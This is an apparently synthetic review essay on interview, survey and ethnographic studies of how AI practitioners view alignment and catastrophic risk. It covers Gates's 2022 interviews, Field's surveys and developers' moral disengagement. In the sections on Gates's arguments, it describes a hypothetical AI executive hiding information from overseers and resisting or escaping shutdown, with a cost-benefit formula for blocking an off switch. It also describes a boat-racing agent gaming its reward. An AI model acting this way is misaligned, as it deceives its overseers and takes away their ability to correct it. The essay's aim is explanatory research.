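# How AI Practitioners Understand Alignment and Catastrophic Risk: Interview and Ethnographic Studies

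## Who has been studied, by what methods, and the question the studies raise

Since about 2020, sociologists, computer scientists and people in the AI safety field have interviewed people who build AI about the harm it might do. The interviewees include university researchers, engineers at ordinary companies, ethics staff, safety specialists and employees of the firms that train the largest models. Many of them say AI could do great harm, and some say the harm could be as large as human extinction, but most continue to build it.

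RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an article by a team that surveyed several thousand researchers, mentions in passing that many of the "doomers" in the headlines are "the same people researching and building these systems day to day". This can look like hypocrisy, or like a sign that the warnings are marketing, and either may be true of particular people. Headlines can't settle the question, because they may pair one person's warning with another person's engineering, and there is a puzzle only when the same person does both. Answering it requires asking the same person what they fear, what they did at work last week, and how the two fit together. The belief-practice gap is the difference between the risk people say they see and what they do at work.

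AI safety researchers seldom study people. *Whose Safety?* (2026) covers 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025 and reports that about 1% of them do.

### The terms

A practitioner is anyone who builds, tests or studies AI systems for a living. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers or users intend, or, in the wording of *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), "ensuring AI systems behave in accordance with human intentions". For example, a support chatbot rewarded for high customer ratings would be slightly misaligned if it learned to flatter customers into giving them, because it would raise its ratings without doing what its owners wanted. The people who worry most about misalignment fear the same failure in a system capable enough to resist correction.

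Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of a society or larger. Existential risk is the part of it that includes human extinction or permanent loss of control. Experts interpret even the narrower term differently. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), an interviewer asked 17 safety experts whether AI could bring about an "existential catastrophe". They most often took the phrase in the philosopher Toby Ord's sense, as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which requires neither extinction nor a single dramatic event. Some talked about machines taking over and others about lasting damage to society.

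Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches people across most mental work, though people use different thresholds. The same interviewer avoided the term and asked about "human-level AI", meaning a system that does roughly all economically valuable mental tasks more cheaply than a person. Interviewees often called this a bad definition, proposed a better one, and answered using that.

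A frontier company is a firm that trains the most capable general models. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) restricts the label to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

### How an interview study is made

Most of the evidence comes from semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer works from a fixed list of topics but may follow up freely. Turning these interviews into a study takes five steps.

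Recruitment methods affect who ends up in these studies. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, sent cold emails to researchers with papers at two big machine learning conferences, offering payment and not mentioning AI safety. Gates recalled a response rate of usually under 5%, which tilted the sample towards "friendly, sociable people who wanted to talk about their work". Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25. They found seven through published papers, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and "snowballing", which meant asking interviewees to suggest others who might disagree. Company staff are harder to reach. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many who refused cited non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers.

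The studies also differ in how much their questions steer interviewees. Field and colleagues wrote 14 core questions in three blocks (what automated AI research would look like, what organisations would do with it, and what the risks are) and gave interviewees a definition whenever a key term first came up. This makes answers comparable, but it also gives interviewees the researchers' wording. Other teams gave interviewees more freedom. *Physicians' and Machine Learning Researchers' Perspectives on Ethical Issues* rests on deliberately broad questions, so that people could raise what mattered to them. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) declined to define ethics and asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were asked to work on. In Gates's study, the interviewer laid out reasons to be concerned about long-term risk and discussed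 them with the researcher being interviewed. An interview like that records how someone responds to an argument in the first hour of hearing it, and the transcript may not show whether the person was already worried.

In the third step, teams record the conversation, transcribe it and replace names with numbers or pseudonyms. Four of Ali and colleagues' 25 interviewees refused to be recorded because they feared for their positions, so the evidence from those interviews is the interviewer's notes.

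Then the researchers code the transcripts, which means attaching short labels to passages, and finally they group the labels into themes. Readers rarely see the coding, and a good deal turns on it. Suppose an interviewer asks an engineer whether her product worries her, and she answers (the example is invented):

> "A bit, yes. But I do the data pipeline. Three levels up they decide whether it ships, and nobody up there is asking me."

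Two researchers can code the same interview answer differently. One notices "I do the data pipeline" and labels the answer *responsibility lies elsewhere*, while the other notices "nobody up there is asking me" and labels it *no power to act*. Both labels fit, but the first supports a theme about developers excusing themselves and the second a theme about companies ignoring their staff. With twenty such answers, the two researchers would publish different explanations of the puzzle from the same recordings.

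The standard safeguard is to have two people label the same passages separately and measure how often they agree, with a correction for luck. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of passages on which the coders agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Two coders who agree on 80 passages in 100, where chance would give 50, score (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than guessing.

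The studies coded their interviews in different ways. In Widder and colleagues' study, two authors coded the interviews together, first labelling freely and then using a fixed list of codes. Field alone devised the codes for Field and colleagues' study, so it has no score for agreement between coders. To make the charts that sort interviewees into camps, the team gave Claude the transcripts one at a time and allowed it to answer "unsure". Claude is made by Anthropic, one of the companies whose researchers took part in the study. Ali and colleagues read their material first without applying a theory, then again using a theory about organisations whose official policies drift away from daily practice. A second reading of that kind sharpens the themes, but it also makes themes that fit the theory easier to find.

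### Ethnography and journalism

Interviews record what people say they do. Widder and colleagues note that this can mislead because people give answers that make them look good and, in hindsight, make past events sound neater than they were. Ethnography avoids part of this problem because the ethnographer, who usually conducts interviews too, spends a long time among the people being studied and watches them work, seeing who speaks up at a launch meeting and who keeps quiet. Ethnography would be the ideal method for studying the gap between belief and practice, since the ethnographer sees the practice directly.

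Researchers in this literature mostly observe practitioners outside the office. Ahmed and colleagues published an ethnography of the AI safety community in 2024, and *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the ethnography's sites as forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. Ali and colleagues supplemented their interviews with about 40 hours of observation at talks, conferences and webinars. These settings show how members of a community talk to one another, but not how worried engineers act under deadlines.

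Journalists also talk to insiders, and may learn things no university researcher would, because a source with a grievance can go to a reporter without the legal department's approval. But reporters pick the most telling sources and print what is new. Interview researchers ask everyone much the same questions, keep the dull answers as well as the striking ones, and publish their methods so that readers can see how they reached their conclusions.

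### What such studies can establish

Interviews can show that a view exists among practitioners, what reasons people give for it, and how one person holds two opinions that seem to conflict. For these purposes, twenty good interviews may be more useful than a questionnaire sent to thousands, which offers only the answers its designers thought of.

These studies are poorly suited to estimating how common a view is among practitioners. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, "seven of 17 respondents said X" does not mean that the other ten disagreed, because the questions changed as the interviews went on and not every topic came up with everyone. The seven are just the people who thought X worth raising. Widder and colleagues say their volunteers cannot show how common any concern is, since they recruited people who had one. Even a random sample of 25 researchers would give only a rough estimate. If five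 of them held a view, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere between about 7% and 41%. Field and colleagues did not choose their 25 participants at random, and they claim no consensus.

Surveys come closer to showing how common a view is, but low response rates can leave the answer very uncertain. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 randomly selected people who had written AI papers. They report a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the 7,595 people who started the questionnaire, but only 5,318, or about 5% of those invited, finished it. Suppose a tenth of those who finished hold some view. The share among everyone invited could then be anywhere from about 0.5%, if none of the people who didn't finish hold it, to about 95.2%, if all of them do. Both extremes are implausible, but only outside evidence about the people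 who didn't finish can narrow the range.

Surveys also involve coding. O'Donovan and colleagues asked an open question about what worried people most and got 3,718 answers. One researcher sorted a tenth of them into 65 categories, which the team discussed and reduced to 51. Each answer could be assigned to up to three categories. The team put answers about "black box" models in the same category as answers about transparency, but other researchers might have split them into two smaller categories.

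### Five groups

The studies cover five groups, and a result from one does not automatically hold for the next.

Academic machine learning researchers make up much of Gates's sample and 77% of O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents, counting research institute staff. *The Ethical Agency of AI Developers* covers developers in ordinary firms. Widder and colleagues' study does too, and it included contractors, non-profits and companies outside the technology industry, though not all of its engineers build AI. Ali and colleagues mainly studied ethics staff, whose job is to bring concerns such as fairness and privacy into products. Widder (2024) also interviewed people about ethics work for *Epistemic Power, Objectivity and Gender in AI Ethics Labor*.

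*Big Picture AI Safety* and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) both draw on interviews with safety researchers. Everyone interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* already took existential risk at least somewhat seriously. The 2023 review drew on six researchers and no sceptics because the team thought people who worked on the risk would know the evidence best, which is sensible for a review of arguments but makes the sample useless for measuring opinion. The puzzle is sharpest for staff at frontier companies, and among the studies in the table below, only Field and colleagues report them separately, with seven current and four former employees. Field and colleagues also cite two smaller studies on the automation of AI research, for which Owen interviewed eight researchers and Leibowich, Jurkovic and Davidson interviewed five.

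| Study | Year | Number interviewed | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates | 2022 | 97 | Mostly academic machine learning researchers |
| Widder and colleagues | 2023 | 21, plus 115 survey answers | Software engineers in many kinds of firm |
| *The Ethical Agency of AI Developers* | – | 40 | AI developers |
| Ali and colleagues | 2023 | 25, plus observation | Mostly ethics staff at technology companies |
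| *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* | 2023 | 6 | Researchers working on existential risk |
| *Big Picture AI Safety* | 2024 | 17 | Safety researchers |
| Widder | 2024 | 75 | Technologists, about AI ethics work |
| Ahmed and colleagues | 2024 | Ethnographic observation | The AI safety community |
| Field and colleagues | 2026 | 25 | Frontier company staff (11, four of them former), academics (9), others (5) |

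The groups differ in what they have read and in what they count as a risk. Safety research grew out of writing by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky on machines more capable than people, while AI ethics gained momentum from documented harms by systems already in use, as *Studying People to Study AI* recounts. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 experts, found that their familiarity with the safety field's ideas varied widely.

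The practitioners studied also differ in what their employers let them do. The experience of an ethics specialist who can't get a product launch delayed tells us little about that of a safety researcher hired to look for catastrophic risks, who may have more influence or only a better title. People choose their workplaces before anyone interviews them. Some of Field and colleagues' interviewees remarked that "deep believers" leave universities for frontier companies, so differences between professors and company staff could come from who joins as much as from how the company changes them afterwards.

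Researchers and practitioners offer four explanations of why people who see the danger keep building. The first is that worry depends on knowing the arguments, since most practitioners who build calmly have never worked through the case for catastrophe, and those who have tend to take it seriously. The second is that developers assign responsibility to managers, customers or regulators, so a sincere worry about AI never becomes a worry about their own work. The third is that companies limit what worried staff can do through launch schedules, performance measures and the personal consequences of objecting. The fourth accepts the builders' own reasoning that someone will develop this technology anyway, so a person who fears it does more good inside a frontier company than outside.

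## The view that worry depends on knowing the arguments

A researcher can build AI systems for years without hearing the argument that such systems might cause a catastrophe. Machine learning courses teach statistics and optimisation, and most of the writing about uncontrollable AI comes from outside them. Some people who study practitioners think this unfamiliarity with the arguments is the main reason so many practitioners are calm.

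This view has a lot in its favour. It assumes only that practitioners are busy, not that they are hypocrites or cowards. It fits the objections that sceptics tend to raise. Several of these, such as that someone would switch the system off or that nobody would design it that badly, have standard replies that the sceptics often seem not to have heard. The view also predicts that many researchers who have never heard the arguments should be persuaded if someone explains them.

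### Gates's interviews

Vael Gates came close to testing that prediction in February and March 2022, in 97 Zoom interviews of 40 to 60 minutes. Gates (2022) described the design in a talk at Stanford that June. The project's web page, *Interviews*, describes 92 of the interviewees as "randomly selected" from submissions to the 2021 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, and the other five as outside recommendations. The people Gates invited were closer to a random sample than the people who agreed. If under 5% of the people invited replied, as Gates recalled, those 92 interviews took roughly 1,800 emails or more.

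The typical interviewee was a young man at a university. Of the 97, 87 were men, 38 were doctoral students and 57 worked in the United States. The team estimated from graduation dates that their median age was about 30. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates (2022) describes the five recommended people as generally more senior and "particularly useful to talk to about their opinions about safety".

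The interviews opened with general questions rather than catastrophic risk. *Interview with David Duvenaud* (Gates, 2022) begins with a "softball section" on Duvenaud's work and how he came to it. Gates then asked about the biggest benefits and risks of AI. The anonymous computational neuroscientist in *Interview with cvgig* (2022) warned that their answer "might be a little bit divergent", given their field. Others hoped for better healthcare and self-driving cars, and worried about biased algorithms, surveillance, manipulation and military use. A few feared another "AI winter", a long slump in funding and progress.

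Gates then asked what the world would look like in at least 50 years. Most people hadn't thought about it. One pointed out that the question is hard because what counts as AI "has changed dramatically over the past 50 years". Gates turned to the arguments only after this.

### The arguments as interviewees heard them

**Very capable AI may arrive.** Gates began with 2012, when an image-recognition network called AlexNet set off the boom in deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Ten years later GPT-3, a language model, could write passable text, translate, and do some coding and maths. Money and talented people were pouring into the field, nations were competing, and algorithms and hardware kept improving. Gates said this approach might scale up to very general systems or might stall until somebody found a new one. Gates then asked whether any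 system would ever be able to do the job of a chief executive or a scientist, and if so, when.

**Such a system may pursue the wrong thing.** Gates asked interviewees to imagine an AI chief executive told to maximise profit, try not to exploit people, not run out of money and avoid side effects. A person would fill in the gaps in these instructions, but a machine learning system needs them as a mathematical quantity to optimise, and nobody knows how to write "don't exploit people" that way. Designers therefore write down an approximation, and the system optimises that. Gates then asked interviewees what they thought of the claim that highly intelligent systems "will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended", and that this is dangerous.

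In the Stanford talk, Gates illustrated the alignment problem with a real case. Developers trained an AI to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming that points went with winning. The AI found a corner of the course where bonus items kept reappearing and circled there collecting them, scoring very well without ever trying to win the race.

The AI chief executive may resist correction. It notices that some of its plans fail because people shut it down. If it needs human approval for its plans and the humans want a one-page memo, it can leave out whatever would make them refuse. It avoids being stopped because that would get in the way of its goal. Gates was careful to say that nobody had given this system a survival instinct.

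This is the argument from instrumental incentives. The more general claim, *instrumental convergence*, is that almost any final goal makes certain intermediate goals useful, including self-preservation, acquiring resources and self-improvement. Gates credited this claim to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's version is that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead.

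A little arithmetic (not part of Gates's script) makes the assumptions easier to see. Say the system gets value $V$ if its plan succeeds, people will shut it down first with probability $p$, and blocking the shutdown would cost it $c$. If it leaves the off switch alone, it can expect $(1-p)V$. If it blocks the switch, it gets $V - c$. Blocking is better whenever

$$c < pV.$$

With $V = 100$ and a 30% chance of shutdown, blocking the switch is worthwhile for the system if doing so uses up less than 30 in value. This holds whatever the goal is, but it assumes that the system plans ahead, knows the switch exists, can reach it, and puts no value on letting people correct it. Most of the objections Gates heard were that one of these assumptions is false.

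The alarming conclusion depends on both of the last two arguments. Engineers normally deal with a badly specified goal by noticing the bad behaviour and fixing it. Gates argued in the talk that if the system has a reason to prevent the fix, people may get only one chance to specify the goal correctly.

### How the researchers answered

At some point in the conversation, 73 of the 97 said that very capable AI would come and 30 said it wouldn't, so some said both. Of those who expected it, 32% thought it would take less than 50 years, 40% said 50 to 200 years, 18% said longer, and 28% gave a very wide range. Some gave more than one answer. People who thought it would never happen mostly said they couldn't see it coming from current progress. Others told Gates that human creativity was special, or that real intelligence needs a body. Gates would reply that evolution had produced human intelligence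 and that engineers are often more efficient than evolution.

On the two arguments for danger, Gates's team counted as follows:

| Argument | People who answered | Ever called it valid | Ever called it invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | 95 | 55 | 58 |
| Instrumental incentives | 91 | 55 | 51 |

The team treated anyone who ever called an argument valid as accepting it, which gives 58% acceptance for the alignment problem and 60% for instrumental incentives. But of 95 people, 55 called the alignment argument valid at some point and 58 called it invalid, so at least 18 must have said both within the hour. At least 15 did the same with instrumental incentives. If the team had instead treated anyone who ever called an argument invalid as rejecting it, acceptance would be at most 39% for alignment and 44% for instrumental incentives. Some of the people who said both may have raised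 an objection, heard Gates's reply and then accepted the argument, as the view predicts. Others may have agreed at first and then thought of a problem, and the totals don't show how many did each.

The most common objections to the alignment argument were that ordinary progress would solve the problem, that developers would test systems before releasing them, and that nobody would write the objective so carelessly. Some people said that perfect alignment isn't necessary, or that humans are misaligned with one another and society still functions. Gates answered that most humans have little power and that they share a biology and much of their culture, while an AI's values could be much stranger.

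People objected to the argument about instrumental incentives by saying that "reward functions don't work this way", or that humans or other AIs would oversee the system. Some said people could physically stop the machine. Gates often replied that a system that reasons as well as a person may foresee the attempt and copy itself elsewhere first. A few suggested not telling the AI that anyone could shut it down, but Gates doubted that a system that had to navigate the real world would remain unaware of this for long.

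Some of these objections do look like gaps in knowledge. Someone who proposes pulling the plug, and has never considered that a capable system might anticipate this, is missing a step of the argument. Other objections are judgements about timing and priorities, which a person can hold while knowing the whole literature on instrumental convergence. Several researchers told Gates that nobody can predict how future systems will fail until those systems are closer. Gates was "quite sympathetic" to this, since someone worrying about alignment in the 1950s, without knowing about deep learning, could hardly have made much progress. Seventeen people thought misuse by humans was the bigger problem. Russia invaded Ukraine while the interviews were under way, and 11 people thought AI less dangerous than other large-scale threats.

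Gates also asked interviewees whether they had heard of AI safety (76% had) and of AI alignment (41% had). *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2022) concluded that people who had heard of either were "weakly but fairly robustly" more sympathetic to the arguments. The correlation between having heard of AI safety and accepting the alignment argument was indeed weak, at 0.19 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and it narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. But 30 of the 55 people who accepted the alignment argument during the call had never heard of AI alignment before.

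Researchers at higher-ranked universities were also more likely to accept both arguments (a correlation of 0.37 among 67 people). Gates made many such comparisons without correcting for their number, so some would look strong by chance. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that the case for catastrophe appeals mainly to people who don't understand machine learning.

### Five or six months later

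At the end of July 2022, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees two yes-or-no questions: whether the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and whether it had caused them to take any new actions in their work. (The other 11 had already agreed to share their transcripts, so Gates did not need to email them for permission.) Of the 82 who replied, 42 (51%) reported a lasting effect on their beliefs and 12 (15%) reported a new action at work.

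Gates did not ask which way respondents' beliefs had moved, so this result does not show that half the researchers became more worried. About 21 of the 47 respondents who had accepted the alignment argument during the interview reported a lasting effect, as did about 21 of the other 35, most of whom had rejected it. The sceptics may have been persuaded afterwards, or they may have enjoyed thinking through why they disagreed, which is closer to how Gates's team interpreted the result.

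The figures on new actions fit the view better. Around nine of the 47 people who had accepted the alignment argument did something new at work, compared with about three of the other 35, and almost all of those who did had never heard of alignment before the interview. But with only 12 people, two or three different answers would change the pattern. Gates also found it "hard to know" what the new actions amounted to, though some people sent comments that mentioned projects and decisions.

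Gates had asked some people during the interview whether they had changed their minds about anything, and 24 of the 58 with an answer (41%) said yes. That share is too high for the whole group, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have changed their minds. Those who said yes were much more likely to report a lasting effect months later (a correlation of 0.49).

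### Field's survey

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field used a questionnaire to study the same question. He used Claude to extract objections from 42 of the Gates interviews, turned the most common into nine statements, and asked 111 experts to rate their agreement with each on a five-point scale. He also asked how well they knew eight technical terms, four from mainstream machine learning and four from safety research.

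The answers fell into two clusters. Some experts see *AI as a controllable tool*. They tend to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Others see *AI as an uncontrollable agent*. They tend to expect drives towards self-preservation to emerge in advanced systems, and they think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. People in the tool cluster wanted AGI sooner and knew less of the safety vocabulary. Average agreement differed by occupation, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

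| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

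The gaps between safety researchers and everyone else are large, but Field seems to have had answers from only seven safety researchers, since the group's averages are all exact multiples of one-seventh.

His best-known result concerns instrumental convergence. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% of the experts "had heard of" it, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who said they knew the idea well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name, and the remaining sixth or so knew a little. A third of the experts were equally unfamiliar with the alignment problem, and 58% with scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. But 43% also barely knew *empirical risk minimisation*, a standard term in the theory of machine learning, so unfamiliarity with a term may reflect specialisation rather than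 neglect.

People who were more familiar with AI safety concepts tended to worry more, as the view requires. Among people who knew scalable oversight well, 15% agreed that people can always just turn the AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. People more familiar with instrumental convergence were also less likely to think catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers ($0.23^2 \approx 0.05$). Field writes in his conclusion that lack of familiarity "strongly correlated" with lower concern, which is hard to reconcile with that figure.

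Knowing a term is also a poor measure of whether someone has thought about the idea. Most of Field's experts didn't know the phrase "instrumental convergence", yet 51% agreed that self-preservation and control drives will emerge in advanced AIs, which is much of what the phrase means. And 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so many people who didn't know the term must have had some of the concern.

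Field then ran a small experiment. Each participant read one of four short texts, allocated at random, and rated the nine statements again. Three of the texts were a piece by Stuart Russell on alignment, Bill Joy's older warning about dangerous technologies, and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, a WIRED article on preventing malicious uses of AI, was the comparison because it mentions neither AGI nor extinction. Participants found Russell's text the most convincing. Their opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance, and they reacted to all four texts in much the same way. One participant complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

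Taken at face value, this is bad for the view, since people met the arguments and stayed put. But only 87 participants got past the reading, which leaves about 22 per text. For two groups of size $n$ and a spread of answers $\sigma$, the smallest difference that an experiment will usually detect is roughly

$$2.8\,\sigma\sqrt{2/n}.$$

With $n = 22$ and the 1.19 spread Field reports for the statement that risks are overstated, the smallest shift the study could reliably detect is about one full point on a five-point scale. Comparing each person's answers before and after reading makes somewhat smaller shifts detectable, but Field could still easily have missed a shift of a quarter of a point, which is about as much as five minutes' reading might produce.

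Defenders of the view can also reply that a passage of text is the wrong way to present the arguments. With Gates's help, Lukas Trötzmüller built *AI Safety Arguments*, an interactive web guide based on the interviewees' objections. When they introduced it, they doubted that it could replace "a real conversation" and worried that long written rebuttals might harden some readers' resistance. In conversation, a person can raise the one objection that matters to them and get an answer.

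### Does knowing the arguments cause the worry?

That reply has a weakness, because a conversation involves more than arguments. Gates compared these interviews to therapy and thought the relationship between the two people affected openness to discussion "separate from the persuasiveness of the arguments". The interviewer was friendly, well informed and from Stanford, and was paying for the interviewee's time. Gates also did much of the arguing, answering objections as they came up, and nobody argued the sceptics' side with equal skill. To test whether the arguments themselves persuaded people, an equally friendly and well-informed interviewer would have to tell researchers that the risk is overblown, then count how many reported a lasting effect.

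Because the interviewer presented the arguments, the 58% is the share of participants who accept an argument when they hear it, which may be far larger than the share who would raise it themselves. The University College London team whose survey Karanam describes asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most, without presenting any arguments. The 58% is also less certain because one person, who knew what the study was about, did most of the transcript labelling, and no second coder worked independently.

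The direction of cause is also unclear. Reading about instrumental convergence may make people worried, or worried people may seek out the reading. Field's sample almost certainly includes people of the second kind, because he recruited most of his safety researchers through an AI safety fellowship, and its applicants were probably worried already. Such people know the vocabulary and fear the outcome, so even a few of them would produce a correlation between the two in a survey of 111, whether or not reading had ever changed anyone's mind.

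Expecting AGI to arrive may lead people both to worry and to learn the arguments. Gates found that this expectation was "approximately a prerequisite" for concern. In the interviews, it correlated more strongly with accepting the alignment argument (0.28) than having heard of AI safety did. Someone who expects AGI in 20 years has a reason to worry and to read about it that someone who expects it in 300 years lacks.

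Defenders of this view have decent answers. The interviews are much less exposed to reverse causation than Field's survey, because the invitation didn't mention risks from advanced AI, so nobody volunteered in order to talk about them. People also change their expectations about AGI in response to argument. Of the 30 people who at some point told Gates that AGI would never come, nine also gave a date for it. Gates looked at four of the nine transcripts, and in all four the person said "never" before giving a date.

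Nonresponse is a problem for both studies. The people who agreed to talk to Gates may be more sociable and easier to persuade than those who ignored the email. Field got replies from about 10% of the 1,090 people he contacted, and he acknowledges that experts already interested in safety may have been more likely to answer. If so, his figures overstate how familiar the profession is with safety ideas. That would support the claim that many researchers don't know the arguments, but it wouldn't show that their ignorance is why they are calm.

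The interviews are also old. Gates finished them before a run of impressive models in spring 2022, which Gates told the Stanford audience might have changed some answers, and months before ChatGPT appeared that November. "I can't see it based on current progress" was a reasonable thing to say in February 2022, but it depended on the progress made by then. Newspapers have since taken up the subject of extinction from AI, which allows a second test of the view. If it is right, worry should spread as the arguments do. Field's survey is only a rough check, since he sampled differently and asked different questions. In 2022, 59% of Gates's interviewees hadn't heard of alignment. In Field's survey, published in 2025, only a third had never heard of it or knew just the name. Yet 43% of his experts thought catastrophic risks were overstated, and 42% thought AGI was too far away to be worth worrying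 about. Many people have evidently met the arguments and remain unpersuaded.

One reader of the first transcripts commented to Gates that, in their experience, many AI researchers knew the arguments well, had often read at least part of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and held "more nuanced views" than safety people gave them credit for. Gates replied that this was true of the five researchers chosen for their opinions but not of the conference authors, most of whom had hardly thought about the far future. Both can be right, because they were describing different people. But in answer to a question at the Stanford talk, Gates said that the researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind had heard of the alignment problem. Ignorance might explain why a doctoral student in computer vision is calm, but it can't explain why well-informed staff at frontier companies keep building AI. Field and colleagues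 later sought out such staff to discuss automated AI research.

Accepting the arguments also didn't make Gates's interviewees much keener to act on them. Gates asked some of them whether they would work on alignment. Of those who answered, 37 had accepted the argument that highly intelligent systems would dangerously miss their designers' intentions, and 25 of them said no. Nine of the 13 who had not accepted it also said no, almost the same proportion. Gates mostly skipped this question with people who had rejected the arguments, so those 13 were probably the more open-minded sceptics, and a fair comparison would show some difference.

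Gates attributed this to a different gap in knowledge: researchers wanted to hear about specific technical problems close to their own skills, and the interview had given them philosophy. This is plausible and would preserve part of the view, since a person might need to know both the danger and what work they could do about it. But 13 people said they were interested in alignment research if they could learn more or find a suitable question, and when Gates wrote to them months later, none reported having done anything new at work. Among those who said no, some wanted to see examples of the danger in existing systems, and others felt they weren't close enough to the front of the field to be useful. Others said they had their own research priorities and that this was not their problem to address.

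## The view that developers place responsibility for harm elsewhere

Some of Gates's interviewees said that the danger was not their problem to address. Someone can give this answer and still accept the argument that the danger is real and that somebody ought to work on it. Studies of ordinary AI developers offer a similar general explanation, in which developers see the harm their work might do but hold other people or the general course of technology responsible.

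Placing responsibility elsewhere can explain why even people who know the arguments about AI risk are calm. Almost any harm from software depends on the decisions of people other than the developer. A manager chose the product, a customer bought it, someone on the customer's staff acted on its output, and a regulator allowed all of this. A developer can truthfully point to any of these people, but each of them can also truthfully point to the others and to the developer.

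### Moral disengagement and many hands

The psychologist Albert Bandura called this kind of reasoning *moral disengagement*. *The Dark Web of Machiavellianism and Psychopathy*, a paper on IT organisations, summarises his theory as holding that most people have standards of conduct and feel guilty when they break them. Moral disengagement is a set of mental manoeuvres that prevent this guilt, letting people do things they would normally condemn.

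Bandura listed eight ways people excuse their own conduct, and *Machiavellian Ways to Academic Cheating*, a paper on students who cheat, groups them by what the person reinterprets. People can reinterpret the act by claiming a higher purpose for it, giving it a milder name or comparing it with something worse. They can reinterpret their own part by passing responsibility to someone else or spreading it over a group. They can play down the consequences, or they can blame the victims or see them as less than human. For example, an engineer whose hiring software rejects too many older applicants might say that human recruiters were worse, that the personnel department sets the cut-off, that the problem affects hardly anyone, or that the applicants should have kept their skills up to date.

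The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the *problem of many hands*, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to say whose fault it is, even when nobody is fooling themselves. Helen Nissenbaum later applied the idea to computing, where dozens or hundreds of developers may build parts of a system without any of them seeing the whole.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how this can go wrong among decent people. Suppose one person has sole charge of checking a system and catches a serious flaw 90% of the time. Now give the job to ten people, each of whom relaxes because nine others are checking, and suppose each catches the flaw only 10% of the time. If they work independently, the chance that all ten miss it is

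$$0.9^{10} \approx 0.35,$$

compared with 0.10 for the single checker.

In Bandura's account, a developer could act but has found a way not to be troubled by the harm, while in Thompson's, the developer may care a great deal but have no way to act. Either might tell an interviewer "that's not my decision", so two researchers can code the same answer differently.

### Forty developers of health-care software

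The most detailed evidence comes from American health care. In *Not in my AI* (2022), Nichol, Halley and colleagues analysed interviews with 40 people who worked on machine-learning software that predicts, for example, which patients will get worse or return to hospital. The team recruited them from 15 organisations between July 2019 and July 2020, mostly through LinkedIn messages, after contacting 76 people. The interviewers asked about benefits, harms and regulation, but not directly about who was responsible for preventing harm, so interviewees who discussed that did so unprompted.

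These developers knew about the harms. *Developer Perspectives on Potential Harms of Machine Learning Predictive Analytics* (Nichol, Sankar and colleagues, 2023) reports that, in the same interviews, people mentioned breaches of privacy, racial bias, doctors losing their skills, and patients who might go untreated because a model had wrongly scored them as low risk. But some of the causes they gave were ones nobody could be blamed for. They described opacity, the difficulty of knowing why a model makes a particular prediction, as inherent in the technology.

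*Not in my AI* sorts the remarks that downplayed a harm or attributed it to somebody else into eight kinds. Four minimise the risk and four minimise the developer's responsibility.

| Kind of remark | What it minimises | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| No difference | Risk | Someone who steals your identity can do you far more damage than someone who reveals your illness, a few conditions aside. |
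| Status quo is worse | Risk | A doctor deciding on gut feeling is scarier than a computer. |
| Risks justified by benefits | Risk | Machine learning has mostly hurt people who were already badly treated, but it has so much to offer medicine. |
| Not in my AI | Risk | Bias may be a problem for other technologies, such as devices, but there isn't much risk in software that advises clinicians. |
| ML doesn't make decisions | Responsibility | The software is like a cartoon dog that points at something, and the clinician goes and looks. |
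| Off-label use | Responsibility | It depends on the users' motives, and the makers intend their product for good. |
| Not my job | Responsibility | The developer isn't a health economist and hasn't tried to optimise for any of that. |
| Regulation prevents harms | Responsibility | The team raised a concern, noted that federal law prevented the harm, and carried on. |

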